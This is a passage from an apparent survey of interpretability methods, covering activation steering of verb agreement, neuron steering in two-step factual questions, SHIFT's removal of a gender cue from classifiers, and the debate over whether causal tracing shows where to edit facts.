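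A similar head exists in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference between singular and plural Spanish verbs only when the subject was plural. For singular subjects, it weakened the preference without reversing it. This could be because the singular is the default, but the model's initial preference may also have been stronger in the singular sentences.

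### Reflecting activations while a model writes

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for a number direction in six models and used it to change verbs in longer generated text. The method, called Algorithmic Core Extraction, searches for directions along which activations vary between sentences and to which the output is sensitive. It collects the activations in a matrix H and the gradients of the verb score in a matrix J, then finds the strongest directions in the product HJᵀ.

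Requiring both properties gives some protection against the misleading patch described earlier. In that example, the activations were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the gradient was (0, 4). The product of each activation with the gradient is zero, so this method would find no direction.

For agreement, one direction q dominated in every model. Schiffman reverses an activation's position along it by reflection:

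h′ = h − 2s[(h − μ) · q] q

The vector μ is the average activation and s is the strength. If an activation is 2 above average along q, setting s = 1 moves it to 2 below average, and setting s = 0.5 moves it to the average.

The tests use sentence beginnings in which a second noun differs in number from the subject, such as "The key to the cabinets". The score is the probability that the model favours plural verbs more strongly after a random plural subject than after a random singular one. A perfect score is 1, and a model whose preference doesn't depend on the subject's number scores 0.5.

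| Model | Unchanged | Direction reflected | Direction removed | Only the direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.911 | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.994 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.934 | 0.023 | 0.217 | 0.997 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.921 | 0.021 | 0.244 | 0.975 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.808 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.918 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.886 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.890 | 0.076 | 0.213 | 0.949 |

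Reflection reversed the preference between singular and plural verbs in all six models. For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01, while the probability of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Keeping only the direction improved agreement, much as the LSTM did better on attractor sentences when only the subject's contribution determined the verb.

Removing the direction gives scores well below 0.5, but a model that had no information about number would score about 0.5. Something else in the activation must still favour the wrong verb form. The likely source is the other noun, because its number is always the opposite of the subject's. The direction is therefore necessary for correct agreement, but it doesn't hold all the information about number at that layer.

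These directions lie close to the output, after the last layer in GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2 and at most four layers before the end in the other models. A change there acts almost directly on the verb's logits, so it could reverse the verb's number even if nobody knew how the model had found the subject. Subtracting the average singular activation from the average plural one gives nearly the same direction (cosine 0.92), so most of this control needs no elaborate method.

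The direction seems to correspond to something the models have in common. Inputs' positions along it correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the part due to whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural.

Reflecting every activation during generation could disrupt words that have nothing to do with agreement. Schiffman therefore decides at each token whether to intervene and how strongly:

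1. Run the model unchanged and add up the probabilities of "is", "are", "was" and "were". If the total is below a threshold, leave the token alone.
2. Otherwise, apply a small reflection and measure how much the preference between singular and plural forms changes.
3. Use this result to estimate the strength that would just reverse the preference, and apply it.

Suppose the preference for the plural is 2.0, and an intervention of strength 0.1 lowers it to 1.6, a fall of 4 per unit of strength. At that rate, reaching −0.2, where the model slightly prefers the singular, takes a strength of 2.2/4 = 0.55.

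With this procedure, GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator". Llama-3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have" and "we has". The verb "have" was not among the four forms used to find the direction, so the effect extends beyond those words. The paper reports agreement violations in all six models, but for generated text it provides only samples, without error counts or fluency measurements. The samples also differ from the originals in content, which is hard to avoid because each new word depends on the ones before it.

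### Control without a complete explanation

The same paper shows that steering can succeed even when the explanation is incomplete. Schiffman repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task, where the model chooses between two names. Reflecting the activation at the last position along a set of 7 to 21 directions, depending on the model, reversed the predicted name almost every time, with scores near 0. But removing those directions left the scores between 0.80 and 1, so the models mostly did not need them.

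A second set of directions, at the repeated name, accounted for much of the difference. When Schiffman removed both sets, scores on new sentences fell to between 0.53 and 0.69, close to chance. Reflecting either set alone still reversed the answer.

Controlling the answer also took fewer directions than disabling the behaviour. Across the two positions, 6 to 51 directions were enough to preserve the answer and to reverse it by reflection, while disabling the behaviour took 16 to 143. The first experiment was enough for changing the name, but an explanation based on it alone would have missed part of the mechanism.

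### Steering a chain of two facts

Steering is better evidence for an explanation when the explanation predicts which wrong answer should appear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

The researchers scored the MLP neurons with RelP and kept 257 with high scores. They then hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To steer a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

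Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. General damage could have produced any answer, so this error is good evidence that the neurons represent the intermediate step. It also fits the proposed order of the steps, because the part of the model that turns a state into its capital kept working.

Steering changed the most probable answer for every group except "state", which has six neurons. These neurons may matter less than their descriptions suggest, or some of the 234 neurons the researchers set aside may serve the same function. The failed edit can't distinguish between these explanations.

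The researchers also varied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their set. In most cases this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", as one would expect if the neuron helps only with the second step.

These results show control over one type of question. The experiment tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city, so it doesn't show what happens when the same neurons are active in unrelated text. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −4 also reverses its sign and quadruples its size, which raises the earlier concern about activations that the model never produces.

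### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

The edits so far make a model give wrong answers. Attribution can also help to make a model better, by showing that it relies on something it should ignore. An early method of this kind built contextual decomposition into training. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations Are Useful*, added a penalty for giving credit to parts of the input that a person had marked as irrelevant:

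loss = prediction error + λ × sum of |CD score − desired score|

The desired score for an irrelevant part is zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in the training images, and the test images reversed the colours. A single pixel shows a digit's colour but not its shape, so the researchers penalised the scores of single pixels. Accuracy on the test images rose from almost zero to roughly 30%.

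A network trained against an attribution score might learn to lower the score while still using the cue, because the score depends on the conventions of CD. Accuracy on data where the cue is misleading is therefore better evidence than the score.

Marks and colleagues remove the cue after training instead. Their method, SHIFT, finds a circuit of sparse features for a classifier. A person then inspects the features and decides which are irrelevant to the task. The researchers set those features to zero and, if necessary, retrain the final layer. SHIFT changes the classifier, whereas Hong and colleagues used DePass to remove misleading words from a prompt.

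The task was to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that uses only profession would match the person's gender 50% of the time.

The circuits contained 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. In the table, "worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups, and all figures are percentages.

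| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
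| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The original classifiers predict gender better than profession. SHIFT nearly eliminates their dependence on gender, and after retraining, they do about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data. Retraining uses the same biased examples, but the classifiers do not start relying on gender again. Removing the same number of random features has no effect, so the improvement depends on which features are removed.

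The side effect is clearest in Gemma. Before retraining, its worst-group accuracy is only 50.0%, so either the removed features also supported the task itself or the final layer had come to depend on them. Applying the edit without retraining would therefore produce a much weaker classifier.

The retrained Gemma classifier reaches 95.0% although only three of the 46 features in its original circuit remain. Much of the information about profession probably comes from parts of the model outside that circuit. The researchers used the circuit to decide what to remove, but they can learn little from it about how the improved classifier works.

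A person's judgement was about as good a guide to which features to remove as labelled test data. SHIFT without retraining, which relies on that judgement, had a worst-group accuracy of 76.0% in Pythia and 50.0% in Gemma. When Marks and colleagues instead removed the features that contributed most to predicting gender on balanced data, the figures were 62.9% and 56.7%. SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows the unwanted cue in advance, but this experiment is an easy test of that claim because the researchers created the bias themselves.

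Removing neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers used balanced data to choose them. In Gemma, gender accuracy rose slightly to 84.3% and accuracy for the worst group fell to 5.6%. The neurons that carry gender also help to identify profession, so removing them damages both. These were neurons in the broad sense, but the hidden neurons that later gave compact agreement circuits might work better.

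### Locating a fact and editing it

In SHIFT, knowing where the cue was made the edit possible. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argued that this does not hold for stored facts. They studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, together with methods that rewrite a model's weights to replace one fact with another. Their argument runs as follows:

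1. Causal tracing identifies the layers that carry a fact. Researchers add noise to the subject in "The Eiffel Tower is in", so the model no longer predicts "Paris". They then restore the original activation at one layer and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.
2. If those layers store the fact, then changing their weights should be an especially effective way to change the fact.
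3. For each fact, edits should therefore work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.
4. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they did not. Tracing effects had almost no correlation with the success of an edit, and the choice of layer predicted success far better. Edits to the same early and middle layers also worked for facts whose tracing effects peaked elsewhere.
5. So tracing does not show where to edit, and a successful edit does not show where the fact was.

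The second premise is the weakest. Suppose three layers add 0, 4 and 1 to the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", for a total of 5. If a researcher rewrote the first layer to add −10, the model would prefer "Rome" by 5, even though that layer contributed nothing to the original answer.

Restoring an activation can also recover the correct answer at a layer that only passes information along. If the weights of layer 5 retrieve "Paris", the activation after layer 15 may still contain it, and restoring that activation may bring the answer back. Tracing finds where information is present during a run, which is not always where the weights produced it.

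The most common reply, which Hase and colleagues also offer, is that tracing and editing answer different questions. It is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that made tracing seem useful for editing. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task closer to tracing. In one, the edit had to make the model give the original answer despite the noise. Tracing effects were then somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

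An edit also has to meet conditions that tracing doesn't measure, such as leaving unrelated facts alone, so even knowing exactly where a fact is stored doesn't show how to change it without damaging others. *SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs for editing, reports that after 1,000 edits in a row to Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary fine-tuning scored 32% on giving the new answers, 11% on generalising them and 2% on preserving unrelated ones.

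Another reply is that whole layers are too coarse a unit to trace. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so tracing might miss a useful difference among them. The SHIFT results support this, because removing features from the circuit changed the classifier and removing random features did not.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested location within a layer more directly in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They set whole rows of a model's weights to zero, each row belonging to one neuron, and compared ways of choosing the rows. Across five language models, attribution methods were much better than methods based on activation or weight size at finding rows the model could do without.

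The same edit also made models refuse requests involving hate and crime when rows were chosen by the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Zeroing the rows with high attribution scores was enough to produce refusals. The models remained fluent and rarely refused harmless requests. Zeroing random rows from the same layers did not work, so a row's depth alone can't explain the effect.

Different attribution methods selected largely different rows, yet editing each set produced refusals. Attribution was a good guide to finding an edit that worked, but the edit's success did not identify a single mechanism. Eswar and colleagues therefore describe the rows as one of several sufficient sets.

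*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that useful places to intervene can be widely spread. It selects small sets of neurons in the attention heads of Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Even very small sets included neurons from several heads, and sets of 64 neurons spanned many layers. For agreement, by contrast, a single head had most of the effect in both Pythia-1b and Gemma 2B, so an agreement edit aimed at one head is a poor guide to edits in general.

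None of these experiments repeats the test by Hase and colleagues with finer components. They remove features or rows, or change activations during a run, whereas editing a fact means writing a new answer into the weights. A direct test would rank individual neurons by their tracing effects for each fact, edit equal-sized sets of neurons from the same layer, and check whether the highest-ranked sets produce better edits.
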